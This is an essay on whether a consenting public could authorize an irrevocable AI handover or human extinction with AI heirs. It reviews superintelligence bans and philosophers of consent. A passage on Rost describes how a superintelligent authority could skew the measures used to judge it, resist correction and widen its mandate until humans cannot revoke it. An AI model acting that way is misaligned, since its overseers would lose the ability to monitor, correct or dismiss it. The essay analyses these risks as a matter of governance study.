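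They start from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose thesis they quote as being that superintelligence built with anything "remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. This prediction makes public approval irrelevant to the result, since people would die whether or not they had voted for the project. The thesis does not cover techniques very unlike today's, or whether people could rightly choose a successor once somebody knew how to build a good one. Soares gave feedback on the draft agreement, but according to the acknowledgments, the people thanked do not necessarily endorse its views, so it would be unfair to attribute the agreement's lack of a public consent condition to him.

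The British proposal has no conditions for lifting the ban. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel took to Parliament, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, punishable by up to life imprisonment. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

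An AI that took over the government for good would need the power to displace human authorities, so the definition comes close to describing the kind of AI an irrevocable handover would require. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a system that could seize power would be illegal even if its makers meant to wait until the voters offered it. ControlAI also provides that an intention to produce benefits "of any kind" is no defence. The prohibition binds the Crown, so ministers could not build such a system either without first changing the law. A supporter of handover might argue that a transfer the voters had approved would not damage national security. But a court would have to look at the damage the system could cause, and an AI able to overpower an army would be hard to defend on that test.

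Sobel has instead used a public mandate as a reason to impose restrictions. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he argued that the governing party had promised in its manifesto to regulate the companies building the most powerful models and should now keep its promise to the British public. This argument gives little indication of what he would do with a mandate to remove restrictions. His case in PoliticsHome rests on the claim that nobody would control a superintelligence built with methods like today's.

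The bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* confirms that Sobel introduced it as a private members' bill. Such bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time. On September 8, 2026, the day Sobel was due to present the bill, Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government would not support it but was open to narrower measures on national security.

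In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence that they call permanent. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, names no conditions for lifting it. They also propose a separate pause on advanced AI, which would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The contrast suggests that they deliberately left out conditions for lifting the ban.

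Sanders and Casar have changed how they describe what the ban would cover. In the summary, superintelligence includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered some existing systems. When they introduced the bill, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, whether or not anyone would object.

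Sanders nevertheless speaks of the public as the proper authority. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", contrasting them with a handful of technology oligarchs. He expects them to want a ban. If they wanted an AI successor instead, his bill would forbid it, even though his statement implies that the choice should be theirs. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the bill and was speaking for himself, was more cautious about how long a ban should last. He said in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The same report, from September 23, 2026, described the bill as unlikely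 to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

These drafters may not reject the public condition they left out, because a legislature already claims to act for the public. The bills sound stricter than the statement, but a later Parliament or Congress could repeal either ban by an ordinary vote, without having to show that scientists think superintelligence can be controlled.

The table sorts these people and texts by whether they accept that a willing public could authorize AI succession.

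| Person or text | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Accepts it for an irrevocable handover; extinction seems excluded | Humanity as a whole may decide, with scientific understanding and after global discussion |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Rejects it | Humanity must remain in control, with no exception for a public that agrees |
| Bengio and Russell | Left open in their launch comments | Both later endorsed the Declaration, which rules it out |
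| Moore | Leans towards rejecting it | Calls building superintelligence immoral; also endorsed the Declaration |
| Prince Harry | Rejects replacement; leaves open who may decide | AI should serve humanity |
| Tegmark | Left open in his launch comment | Cites the public's present opposition |
| Hinton | His signature does not settle it | Wants the ban, with both conditions for lifting it |
| Scher and colleagues | Leave it open | The United States and China would decide when to lift restrictions |
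| ControlAI's bill, introduced by Sobel | Leaves it open | No exit clause, but Parliament could repeal the ban |
| Sanders and Casar | Leave it open | Call the ban permanent, but Congress could repeal it |

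## The case that a consenting public could authorize replacement

Aguirre would leave the decision about an irrevocable handover to humanity as a whole, and Sanders says that the people of the world must determine the future. Neither explains why public agreement would make replacement permissible. A defender can build that explanation from older work on consent, government and human extinction. Most of that work concerns ordinary laws and choices, so parts of the argument extend it beyond its original scope.

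### What consent changes

Under the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, a willing person suffers no wrong. If two men agree to a fist fight and one breaks the other's nose, the loser is hurt but can hardly complain that the winner wronged him, whereas a stranger the winner punched in a queue could.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, uses this maxim to decide when the state may protect people from their own choices. He distinguishes a setback to someone's interests, such as a broken nose or a lost bet, from a wrong, which violates someone's rights. A person who consents to a setback still suffers it but is not wronged. Under Feinberg's harm principle, the state may forbid only setbacks that are also wrongs, so the principle gives it no reason to forbid what a willing adult has validly agreed to.

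Feinberg thinks consent has this force because a competent adult decides what happens to her body and how she lives, much as a sovereign nation decides what happens on its territory. He says her consent is "both necessary and sufficient" for others to treat her body in the ways she agrees to. If she wants an operation that will leave her infertile and a surgeon is willing to perform it, a state that forbids it as wicked or imprudent infringes her autonomy. Feinberg also counts whether to have children among the basic decisions that belong to each person, along with what career to enter and whom to marry.

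The case for replacement requires that public support be sufficient to authorize it. Feinberg gives a reason to think that consent can be sufficient, but only for matters that belong to the person who consents.

He also insists that consent is an act, so a silent wish or passive acquiescence does not authorize anyone to do anything. He makes an exception for emergencies. Someone who sees a truck about to hit a stranger may shove him out of the way, because the stranger would surely agree and there is no time to ask. A company whose polls showed that people would welcome an AI successor could not use this exception, because it would have plenty of time to ask and because the exception covers preventing a serious loss, not providing a benefit.

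### Who could overrule a whole people

Succession would change institutions that people share, so its defenders also need an account of how a people can act together. Thomas Hobbes gives one in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 16, he says that when one person acts on another's authority, the person who gave the authority is the author of the act. For example, a lawyer with power of attorney can sign cheques that draw on her client's account. In chapter 17, people who cannot otherwise live in safety authorize one man or one assembly to act for them all. In chapter 18, Hobbes adds that subjects may not take this authority back when they please, and that a subject who accuses the sovereign of wronging him is accusing himself, because he is the author of whatever the sovereign does.

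If people could authorize an AI in the same way, they would own its decisions and have no grounds to complain about them later. That nearly describes an irrevocable handover (outcome 3). Hobbes had only human rulers in mind, but he wanted a sovereign because it can keep people safe, and a capable AI might do that better than a king. The same reason gives little support to human extinction with AI heirs (outcome 4), because people who set up a protector do not usually want it to outlast them. A defender of outcome 4 could reply that an AI that looked after the last generation until its members died of old age would have protected everyone there was to protect.

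In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends popular authority without relying on a sovereign as absolute as the one Hobbes wanted, which few people today would accept. Waldron argues that people who disagree about justice and rights should make decisions together by majority vote. He calls the usual condition, that the majority must not violate anyone's rights, incoherent because people also disagree about which rights they have. Somebody has to settle that disagreement too, and whoever does so without a vote imposes one disputed view on everybody else.

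In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2012) recounts Waldron's reply to the political theorist Charles Beitz, who thought that equal respect depends partly on a procedure's outcomes. Waldron argued that people disagree about "what counts as a substantively respectful outcome", so a procedure designed around one view of respect fails to respect those who hold another. He suspected that majority decision was the only procedure consistent with equal respect, but doubted that anyone could prove it.

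In *Participation* (1998), Waldron argues that when a majority votes to limit a religious practice, letting the vote stand answers the question of who decides when people disagree about what religious freedom requires. It does not rank the right to participate above religious freedom. A defender of succession can apply the same argument to self-government. People disagree about whether self-government is an inalienable right, which nobody can give up even willingly, or whether a free people may give it up. On Waldron's view, neither side may exempt its answer from a vote.

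If a whole people voted for replacement, it is hard to name anyone with the standing to overrule them. A constitutional court might try, but judges who disagree also decide by majority vote, among far fewer people. Waldron (2006) argues against giving judges the last word on rights in societies where democratic institutions work reasonably well and most people take rights seriously. Scientists can say whether a successor would work as planned, but not whether people are entitled to have one. Another country might step in, and Feinberg allows a state to intervene when its neighbour is about to exterminate some of its own people. But the purpose of that intervention is to rescue victims, so it would not be justified on those grounds if everyone wanted the plan. If all of humanity had voted for replacement, there would be no other country left to intervene.

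An engineer could still refuse to build the successor, since refusing to help doesn't overrule the public's decision. The lack of a higher authority also doesn't show that the public has chosen well, just as a supreme court gets some cases wrong even though no court is above it.

Waldron allows for this in *Rights and Majorities*. Someone who wants a different speed limit can also believe that the present one should stay if most people in the state prefer it. The first belief is about what the limit should be, and the second is about what is legitimate when people disagree. He adds that majority approval is no reason to vote for something, because voting would collapse if everybody tried to vote for whatever the majority thought. The public's authority to approve succession would therefore not help a citizen decide how to vote in a referendum on it.

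### Extinction that wrongs nobody

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers the most extreme outcome, extinction, using T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". The test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule that allowed the act.

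The objection has to be personal, meaning that it concerns what the rule does to someone's well-being, rights or fair treatment. An appeal to the world's total happiness is impersonal, so it cannot defeat a rule by itself. The 2017 article gives animal suffering as an example. If animals are not persons, their pain is not a personal reason against a rule that permits it. But a woman who has built her life around caring for animals could object if the rule prevented her from living by her values.

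Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. Rational life and civilization would be lost.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. Existing people would suffer psychological trauma.

She accepts only the reasons about existing people. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, her doctoral thesis, explains why at greater length. Nobody owes a justification to people who will never exist, because there is no one to receive it. Someone might appeal instead to the value that their lives would have had, but that is an impersonal reason. She rejects the loss of civilization on the same ground and asks who would be there to lament it. (With AI heirs, the answer might be that the AI would, though civilization would then not be entirely lost.)

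Pain, early death and despair are plainly personal reasons. A researcher may see little point in trying to cure cancer if there will soon be no one to cure, and many people want descendants. Forced sterilization would also violate the right to control one's own body. Finneron-Burns thinks that even a painless sterilization that people never discovered would disrespect them.

All these objections depend on how extinction comes about. She concludes that extinction would probably not be wrong if it came about "voluntarily and unanimously" and violated nobody's rights. She struggles to imagine a policy that everyone would accept and that would cause no physical or psychological harm, but thinks one is possible in theory.

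Her argument can be set out in steps:

1. An act is wrong only if someone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.
2. Only people who exist at some time can do so, and only for personal reasons.
3. If humanity ends with a last generation, the only people who could object to its ending are those alive while it happens.
4. If they all freely agree and none of them suffers, none has a personal reason to object.
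5. Ending humanity in this way is therefore not wrong.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the second step because it leaves out people who might have existed. A critic could also challenge the first step by doubting that Scanlon's theory covers everything that makes an act wrong.

Finneron-Burns's argument would permit a willing last generation, but it doesn't give anybody a reason to become one or make AI heirs desirable. In a later paper, *'Humanity'*, she argues that humanity ends if AI replaces people, even if the machines can do everything people did. She sees the survival of such machines without humans as no better than extinction. Derek Shiller, by contrast, argued in 2017 that people should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives.

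### A last generation by choice

Suppose that everyone who could have a child decides, without pressure, not to have one. Eighteen years after the last birth, everyone is an adult who can consent, and they all agree to leave the world's institutions to AI. The AI runs the farms, hospitals and courts while people grow old, and it keeps running them after the last person dies.

The AI helps make this harmless. Without it, the last few million people would be in their eighties, with no one young enough to nurse them or keep the power running, and Finneron-Burns's objection about suffering would apply in full. Some people might also feel less despair if they thought something would continue their work, though some of that work, such as curing cancer, would be of little use to a successor that cannot get the disease.

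The plan does not require a permanent handover, since people could keep the power to dismiss the AI for as long as any of them lived. This matters because consent given once may not last. Feinberg describes a man who signs a living will at forty and can no longer speak for himself at seventy. The document still counts, provided it was valid and he had the chance to change it throughout those thirty years. Prior consent could likewise settle what happens to a woman in the last generation who develops dementia. But if she stays clear-headed and changes her mind about the AI, a permanent handover would leave her no way to dismiss it.

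| Step | What the argument supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Each adult decides to have no children | The decision belongs to each person | Whether people who might have existed have a claim |
| Everyone makes the same decision, so no new generation follows | It wrongs nobody if everyone agrees and nobody suffers | Whether the end of humanity is bad in some other way |
| AI runs essential services, and people can dismiss it | Everyone consents and can withdraw consent | Whether the power to dismiss it works in practice |
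| People give up the power to dismiss it | Everyone consents at the time | Whether that binds those who change their minds |
| AI keeps the institutions after the last death | No human remains whom this could wrong | Whether the AI is worth leaving them to |

Oddly, this makes extinction easier to justify by consent than an irrevocable handover in which humanity survives. If people went on having children under a permanent AI government, every new generation would live under an arrangement it had never accepted and could not change. If people instead stopped having children, everyone living under the arrangement would have agreed to it.

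### From "wrongs nobody" to "permissible"

Even if the plan wrongs nobody, it could still be something people ought not to do. Contractualism is a theory of what people owe to one another, and Finneron-Burns accepts that a voluntary extinction might be bad without wronging anyone. To conclude that the plan is permissible all things considered, a defender needs the further premise that people may do anything that wrongs nobody.

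That premise is doubtful even in small cases. Imagine that everyone alive had grown tired of Bach and agreed to burn every score and recording of his music. Nobody living would have a complaint, but it seems they still shouldn't do it. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) suggests that humanity is valuable for its own sake. People who accept this can say that a generation shouldn't choose to be the last, even if nobody living would object.

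Feinberg also denies that consent clears the other party of all blame. Someone who profits from another person's foolish but voluntary agreement may be exploiting that person, even though the one who agreed has lost the right to complain. A company that persuaded a tired public to let AI replace humanity, and profited from the agreement, could deserve blame in the same way.

A defender might then settle for the more modest claim that nobody would be entitled to stop a willing public. Feinberg and Waldron give this claim better support. Feinberg, who asks what the state may criminalize, denies that it may forbid harmless conduct merely for being immoral. Waldron distinguishes good decisions from legitimate ones, so a people can make a bad choice that others must respect. But showing that others may not interfere with a choice does not show that the choice is right, so this claim falls short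 of authorization.

### From everyone's consent to a majority's

The childless generation was unanimous, but no large public ever is. Suppose that 95 percent of about eight billion people decide to have no children. The other 5 percent, about 400 million people, could still have children, and humanity would continue. The majority could bring about extinction only by stopping the minority from having children.

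*Volenti* does not justify the majority in this, because the 400 million have not consented. They would also have strong personal objections to forced sterilization, and Finneron-Burns says that an objection can defeat a principle even if not everyone shares it. She allows that other people's stronger reasons can outweigh an objection, as when someone kills in self-defence. But other people's children do not threaten the 95 percent. Being a majority does not entitle them to impose childlessness on anyone else, though they may choose it for themselves.

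Feinberg saw that his comparison between people and nations fails here. A person may have a limb removed because limbs have no rights, but the parts of a nation are people, who do have rights, so a state that exterminates some of them cannot say that it is only disposing of what belongs to it.

A handover is different because people share courts and armies. Hobbes has a way to bind the minority. In chapter 16, he says a crowd becomes one person only with the consent of everyone in it. In chapter 18, he says those who vote against the chosen sovereign must still accept it, because by joining the assembly they tacitly agreed to accept the majority's decision. The majority's authority therefore comes from an earlier agreement that included everyone. Humanity has made no such agreement about succession, and most people are born into their countries without ever agreeing to join them.

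Waldron's argument does not require an original agreement. *Waldron on Democracy* states the principle that when people disagree about a matter "on which a common decision is needed", everyone has the right to take part in resolving it on equal terms. Drivers on the same road need one speed limit, but it is less clear that everyone needs the same answer about AI government, because one country could hand over its courts to AI while its neighbour kept human judges. If the AI were powerful enough to govern the neighbour too, a common decision would be needed, but the neighbour's people would then need a vote as well.

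The right to take part also belongs to people who disagree thirty years later. People who lose a vote on the speed limit can campaign to change it, but no one could undo an irrevocable handover, even if members of the majority came to regret their vote. Waldron's argument gives a majority a good claim to choose a handover that a later majority could undo, but a much weaker claim to choose one that rules out any later vote on the subject.

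## The case that no public could authorize replacement

Waldron's argument gives a majority only a weak claim to choose an irrevocable handover (outcome 3). Some people would say that even a unanimous public has no claim to choose it. They can appeal to rights that nobody can give away, the paradox of a democracy that votes to end itself, the unfairness of a defeat that the losers can never reverse, or a value in humanity that does not depend on anyone's agreement. These arguments cover different outcomes and have separate premises, so a reader who rejects one may still accept another.

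### Rights that nobody can give away

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argues that people cannot give a government any power they lack themselves, just as a tenant cannot sell the flat she rents, even if every tenant in the building votes for it. In section 135, he says a legislature has only "the joint power of every member of the society". Locke thinks nobody has "absolute arbitrary power" over his own life or anyone else's, meaning the power to do whatever he likes with it, so people cannot give a ruler that power, however many of them agree. In section 23, he uses the same reasoning to conclude that a man cannot enslave himself by consent.

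This rules out most versions of outcome 3. An AI government that nobody could remove, and that could do as it liked with people's lives, would have a power that voters don't have and so can't give. Locke also thinks people would be foolish to try to give anyone such power. In section 137, he argues that living under one man who has arbitrary power and commands 100,000 men is much more dangerous than living among 100,000 men who each have arbitrary power. A superintelligence in charge of every army would be an extreme case of such a commander.

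Locke does leave room for a limited, revocable handover (outcome 2). In section 141, he says a legislature cannot pass its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only delegated it, but the people themselves may decide who makes their laws. On this view, a parliament could not appoint an AI lawmaker, but the people perhaps could by referendum. Locke wrote of "men", however, and was not considering any other kind of lawmaker. The AI would have to govern by published laws and for the public good, and elsewhere in the treatise he lets the people remove a legislature that betrays its trust.

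It is harder to say whether Locke's argument rules out human extinction with AI heirs (outcome 4). Locke calls the preservation of mankind the fundamental law of nature and says no human sanction is "good, or valid against it", so nobody could authorize a mass killing. If the last generation simply has no children, the answer depends on whether preserving mankind means protecting the people who exist or keeping the species going. In the same section he writes of a power to preserve oneself "and the rest of mankind", which sounds more like protecting people who exist. A couple who have no children also destroy nobody, and they don't give anyone a power that they never had themselves.

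Locke's argument also has a religious premise that many voters would not share. He thinks people lack full power over their own lives because God made and owns them. Feinberg, who gives competent adults authority over their own lives, would deny this. Without the religious premise, Locke needs another reason why people cannot give away lives that belong to them.

Rousseau gives a secular reason in *The Social Contract* (1762). He writes that to renounce liberty is "to renounce being a man", because someone whose will has no freedom cannot act morally. He also considers any agreement to do so void, because one side may demand everything and owes nothing in return.

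Rousseau was answering the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had asked why a whole people could not subject itself to a king if one man could make himself a slave. Rousseau replies that a slave at least gets his keep, whereas a king gets his keep from his subjects. This argument is weak against AI, because an AI that ran the farms and hospitals would feed its subjects and treat their illnesses. His answer to people who praise despots for keeping the peace applies better to AI. He says that dungeons are peaceful too, but that does not make them good places to live.

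Rousseau adds that even people who could give themselves away could not give away their children. An arbitrary government would therefore be legitimate only if each generation were free to accept or reject it, and then, he notes, it would no longer be arbitrary. A handover meets this condition if it is revocable, but not otherwise. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Outcome 4, provided that the last generation keeps its freedom until it dies.

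Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, is the most awkward of these opponents for a defender of consent because he shares the defender's starting point. He thinks society should leave adults alone in what concerns only themselves, partly because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least endurable. Yet he approves of the law's refusal to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. A worker who is free to quit a bad job shows each day he stays that he can bear it, but a slave's staying is no such evidence because he cannot leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

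Likewise, thirty quiet years under an AI government that people cannot remove would not show that they were content. Mill's remedy for the slave is to treat his contract as void, so that he can leave and the courts will not send him back. But if an AI controls the courts and the police, nobody can enforce a ruling that the handover was void. Mill's argument therefore gives people a reason to refuse the handover, but little help once it has happened.

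Mill accepts some joint decisions of this kind. He says that individual liberty implies that any number of people may settle by agreement what concerns them jointly and nobody else. He sees no difficulty "so long as the will of all the persons implicated remains unaltered".

This suggests the best reply to the inalienability arguments, which is that people may end what is theirs. A family firm can close when its owners retire, and a monastery that attracts no novices can sell its buildings. An only child may decide to have no children, even though her family line will end with her. None of these choices puts anyone under a master. If humanity's continuation is a shared project of the same sort, the people engaged in it may end it. The philosopher Toby Handfield gives this some support in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, where he argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial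 ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. People who no longer had those attachments would have much less reason to prolong the species.

The reply works for outcome 4 if everyone agrees to it, but it barely applies to outcome 3, because placing everyone in a project under a permanent ruler does not end the project.

### A democracy that votes to end itself

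Suppose the voters of a democracy choose, by a fair majority, to make one man ruler for life and hold no more elections. Anyone who thinks the majority should always rule seems bound to accept this, even though the majority will never rule again. Karl Popper called this the paradox of democracy in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), and found an early form of it in Plato's criticism of democracy.

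Popper avoided the paradox by defending democracy as a way for people to get rid of a bad government without bloodshed. He did not think the majority was entitled to whatever it wanted. Someone who values elections for Popper's reason need not regard every result as right, so he can resist a vote for tyranny without contradicting himself. An AI government that nobody could dismiss would be a tyranny in Popper's sense, even if it ruled kindly.

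West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, turned a similar idea into law. In March 1933 the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote was hardly free, with Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers around the building, but it followed the form of a constitutional amendment. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule that all state authority comes from the people. Parliament therefore could not lawfully approve a handover that permanently ended elections, however large the majority.

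But Article 79(3) binds only those who amend the Basic Law. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the same limits would bind the people in adopting one. It held that Germany's institutions could not take the country into a European federal state on their own authority, because this would transfer sovereignty irrevocably. The people would have to decide that directly. Like Locke, the court denied the legislature a power without clearly denying it to the people.

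Rousseau also denies the people this power, but he could not appeal to Article 79(3), because he thinks that no fundamental law can bind a whole people, "not even the social contract itself". He argues instead that a people exists only through the agreement that formed it, and that submitting to another sovereign would violate that agreement. The people would then annihilate itself, and "that which is itself nothing can create nothing". This argument seems too quick, because a company's vote to dissolve itself is valid even though the company then ceases to exist.

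A defender of succession can make a better reply than the company's by arguing that these safeguards exist for the sake of later voters. Popper wanted people to be able to dismiss their next government, and the Basic Law was written to protect later Germans from a single bad parliament. Under outcome 4, there may be no later voters to protect. If the last people hold elections until they die, democracy ends with them, without anyone having voted to abolish it.

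That reply does not work for outcome 3, in which people live on for generations without a vote. It also fails if the last generation gives up power irrevocably while its members still have years to live.

### A defeat that lasts for ever

The chance to reverse a defeat also partly explains why people accept it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, and argued that the losers accept this because they expect a fair chance of winning later. An irrevocable handover would remove that reason, a worry also reflected in the principle on lost agency in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The losers would have to accept defeat on every question that politics might ever raise.

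A natural objection to the argument from irreversibility is that democracies often make irreversible decisions. Governments permanently destroy villages when they flood valleys for reservoirs, and parliaments approve wars in which soldiers die. If irreversibility alone put a decision beyond a majority's authority, a majority could not authorize these either.

This shows that a majority may sometimes settle one question permanently. But the villagers can still demand compensation, vote the government out and stop the next reservoir. After an irrevocable handover to AI, people could do none of these things unless the AI let them.

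No one is outvoted in a unanimous decision, but some people may later change their minds. Mill doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should completely bar people from backing out. He had marriage in mind, and a permanent handover would commit people to much more than marriage does.

Outcome 4 can give people longer to reconsider than an irrevocable vote would, because the choice becomes irreversible slowly, over perhaps two decades. People who agree at twenty-five to have no children can change their minds at thirty, and enough of them could do so to keep humanity going. By sixty it is too late for most of them, and there is nobody younger to have children instead.

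One compromise is to allow only handovers that people can revoke. A majority could then try AI government without binding anyone permanently, as long as people really could take power back.

### Powers of revocation that exist only on paper

In 1933, with Newfoundland close to bankruptcy, its legislature asked Britain to suspend the dominion's constitution. From 1934 a British-appointed commission ran the country without elections. In 1948 Newfoundlanders voted to join Canada. They got that vote because Britain was willing to offer it, and they could hardly have forced Britain to do so.

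Rost (2026) asks in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* whether people could take power back from a superintelligence. He considers a cautious arrangement, much more limited than succession. The system has authority over one field, such as checking that countries comply with treaties, and human governments keep every power they have not delegated. They may suspend, replace or dissolve the system under the constitution, and must reauthorize it at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate.

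Even so, he doubts that people could keep it within its limits. He argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable intellects. Few voters could follow a central bank's technical argument about interest rates, for example, but legislators with staff economists can, and that is enough to keep several checks on the bank working.

| Check | Central bank | Superintelligent authority |
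|---|---|---|
| Seeing what it does | It publishes minutes and holds press conferences | People may be unable to follow its reasoning even with full access to it |
| Making it justify itself | Legislators question its officials and can assess the answers | Legislators may be unable to assess the answers |
| Imposing consequences | Politicians can appoint new leaders | It has no officials to replace, and it may be able to evade sanctions |

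Rost thinks the checks on a superintelligence would weaken together, because each depends on people's ability to judge the superintelligence's work for themselves. By contrast, a secretive central bank may still have to answer to legislators, so one weak check need not weaken the others.

To revoke the system's authority, people would first have to notice that something was wrong. Rost points out that the system could influence the measures people used to judge it. It might also change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it.

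They would then have to stop it. Rost sees three ways in which a system more capable than its overseers might accept correction:

- It might want to accept correction, but getting it to want this is the alignment problem over again.
- Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this at that level of capability.
- It might be unable to resist, but that contradicts the assumption that it is so capable.

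He also leaves open the possibility that a capable system would conclude that it should accept correction, because it governs better when people trust it. Its overseers, like Newfoundland, would then keep their power only as long as the other side respected it.

The system's authority could also grow. Legislatures that saw it do well might put it in charge of new fields one at a time, each by a proper vote. In a pandemic or a financial crash, it might act outside its mandate and win approval afterwards because its action had worked. Because the boundaries between fields are vague, it would also have reasons to extend its work from one into the next. Revoking the handover could then leave voters who had approved only a narrow one without most of their government.

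Rost uses an example from the European Union to show how little a formal check may do by itself. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on collective action, such as strikes. This was the first time objections had reached the threshold that forces the European Commission to review a proposal. The Commission withdrew the proposal, though it was free to keep it, and said this was for lack of support among member governments, not because it accepted the objections.

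Rost's argument is partly circular. He calls a gap in capability "radical" when it is wide enough to stop the usual checks from working, so the checks fail by definition. He still has to show that a real superintelligence would open such a gap, and his examples all come from human institutions and simple software. But judging a government's work is a cognitive task, so superintelligence as the 2025 statement describes it would probably do so.

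He does not think every failure is permanent. Researchers may learn to read an AI's reasoning or to build systems that reliably accept shutdown, and several AI systems might check one another. These are reasons to keep working on revocable handovers, but not to assume that a constitutional clause makes a handover revocable. A country could test whether it can still revoke its handover by switching the system off for a month each year and governing without it. If nobody dared to run the test, the handover would probably already be irrevocable.

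### Reasons that a vote does not cancel

Even if everyone agreed and nobody suffered, the end of humanity might still be a loss. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls such positions "further-loss views". On "equivalence views", by contrast, extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad. Finneron-Burns's position is close to this.

Frick compares two reasons to keep humanity going. One is to increase the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. If AI systems can have happy lives, a vast population of them might add more happy lives than humans would. But if humanity itself has the value, AI heirs help only if they somehow continue humanity.

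Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* groups Frick with G. A. Cohen among those who think humanity is worth conserving as an existing thing of value. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep something valuable even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, someone who loves her old dog does not exchange it for a cleverer one. On this view, even if a successionist proved that AI heirs would be wiser and happier than people, that would not be enough to justify the replacement.

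A vote would not remove a reason of this kind, just as Bach's scores would not become worthless if everyone agreed to burn them. But Waldron distinguishes a good decision from a legitimate one, so Frick's argument may show that a public would be wrong to end humanity without showing that it lacked the authority to do so.

Scheffler's lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), the basis for his book *Death and the Afterlife*, start from what people already care about. By "afterlife" he means the ordinary life of "other members of our species" after one's own death, in the words of the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another scenario, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early and humanity ages until it is gone, as in the case of the last generation,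 except that nobody chose it.

Scheffler expects that people in these situations would stop valuing much of what they do. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, gives research in science, technology and medicine as examples. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare includes projects that may succeed only in the distant future. It also says Scheffler attributes people's dismay at the scenario to a conservative streak in valuing, since people want what they value to last. A passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* concludes that, in a specific sense, people's own survival is "less important to us than the survival of the human race".

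Voters could take this as a warning. They might cheerfully approve a last generation and find thirty years later that their work seemed pointless. But Scheffler's reasons depend on people's attachments more than Frick's do, so they have less force against a public that really has stopped caring what comes after it. The philosopher Mark Johnston raised another difficulty when he asked whether Scheffler had made life a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's activities get their value from the next generation, the last generation's activities will have none. Humanity will presumably end some day whatever voters decide, so a vote could change only when the last generation comes and whether anything succeeds it.

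AI heirs could satisfy some of the attachments that Scheffler describes, even though his definition of the afterlife covers only humans. A mathematician who wants somebody to settle her conjecture might be content for an AI to do it, and a historian might be glad that something would go on reading the archives. But AI heirs would not satisfy a man who hopes for great-grandchildren, or a cook who wants people to go on eating the food of her region, even if machines preserved the recipes. Believers would probably disagree about whether machines could practise their religion or only imitate it.

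Frick left open what the survival of humanity consists in. Finneron-Burns discusses a scenario of Frick's in which humans go on existing, but each generation starts from scratch and doesn't know that earlier ones lived. Frick thinks the species survives in this scenario but that much of what people mean by "humanity" does not. The scenario shows at most that a shared past is necessary for much of what people mean by "humanity", not that it is sufficient. A successionist could still find encouragement in it, because AI heirs might remember everything those humans had forgotten, but heirs with perfect records and no human lives might have lost just as much.

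The scenario also bears on outcome 3. If the survival of the species is not all that matters, people under a permanent AI government might also have lost something important. Their history would be intact, but they would have little part in shaping what came next. How much they had lost would depend on whether humanity's value lies partly in people deciding their own future. Anyone who thinks it does can object to a permanent handover even if everybody living under it is happy.

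## The case that public consent is the wrong test

Frick thinks a vote cannot take away humanity's value. Successionists use similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if an AI successor would be worth more than humanity, a vote cannot change that either. Others reject the requirement of public consent without wanting humanity replaced. They oppose the ban on superintelligence, often because they expect the technology to save human lives, and see no reason to wait for public permission.

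### Sutton on a succession that nobody decides

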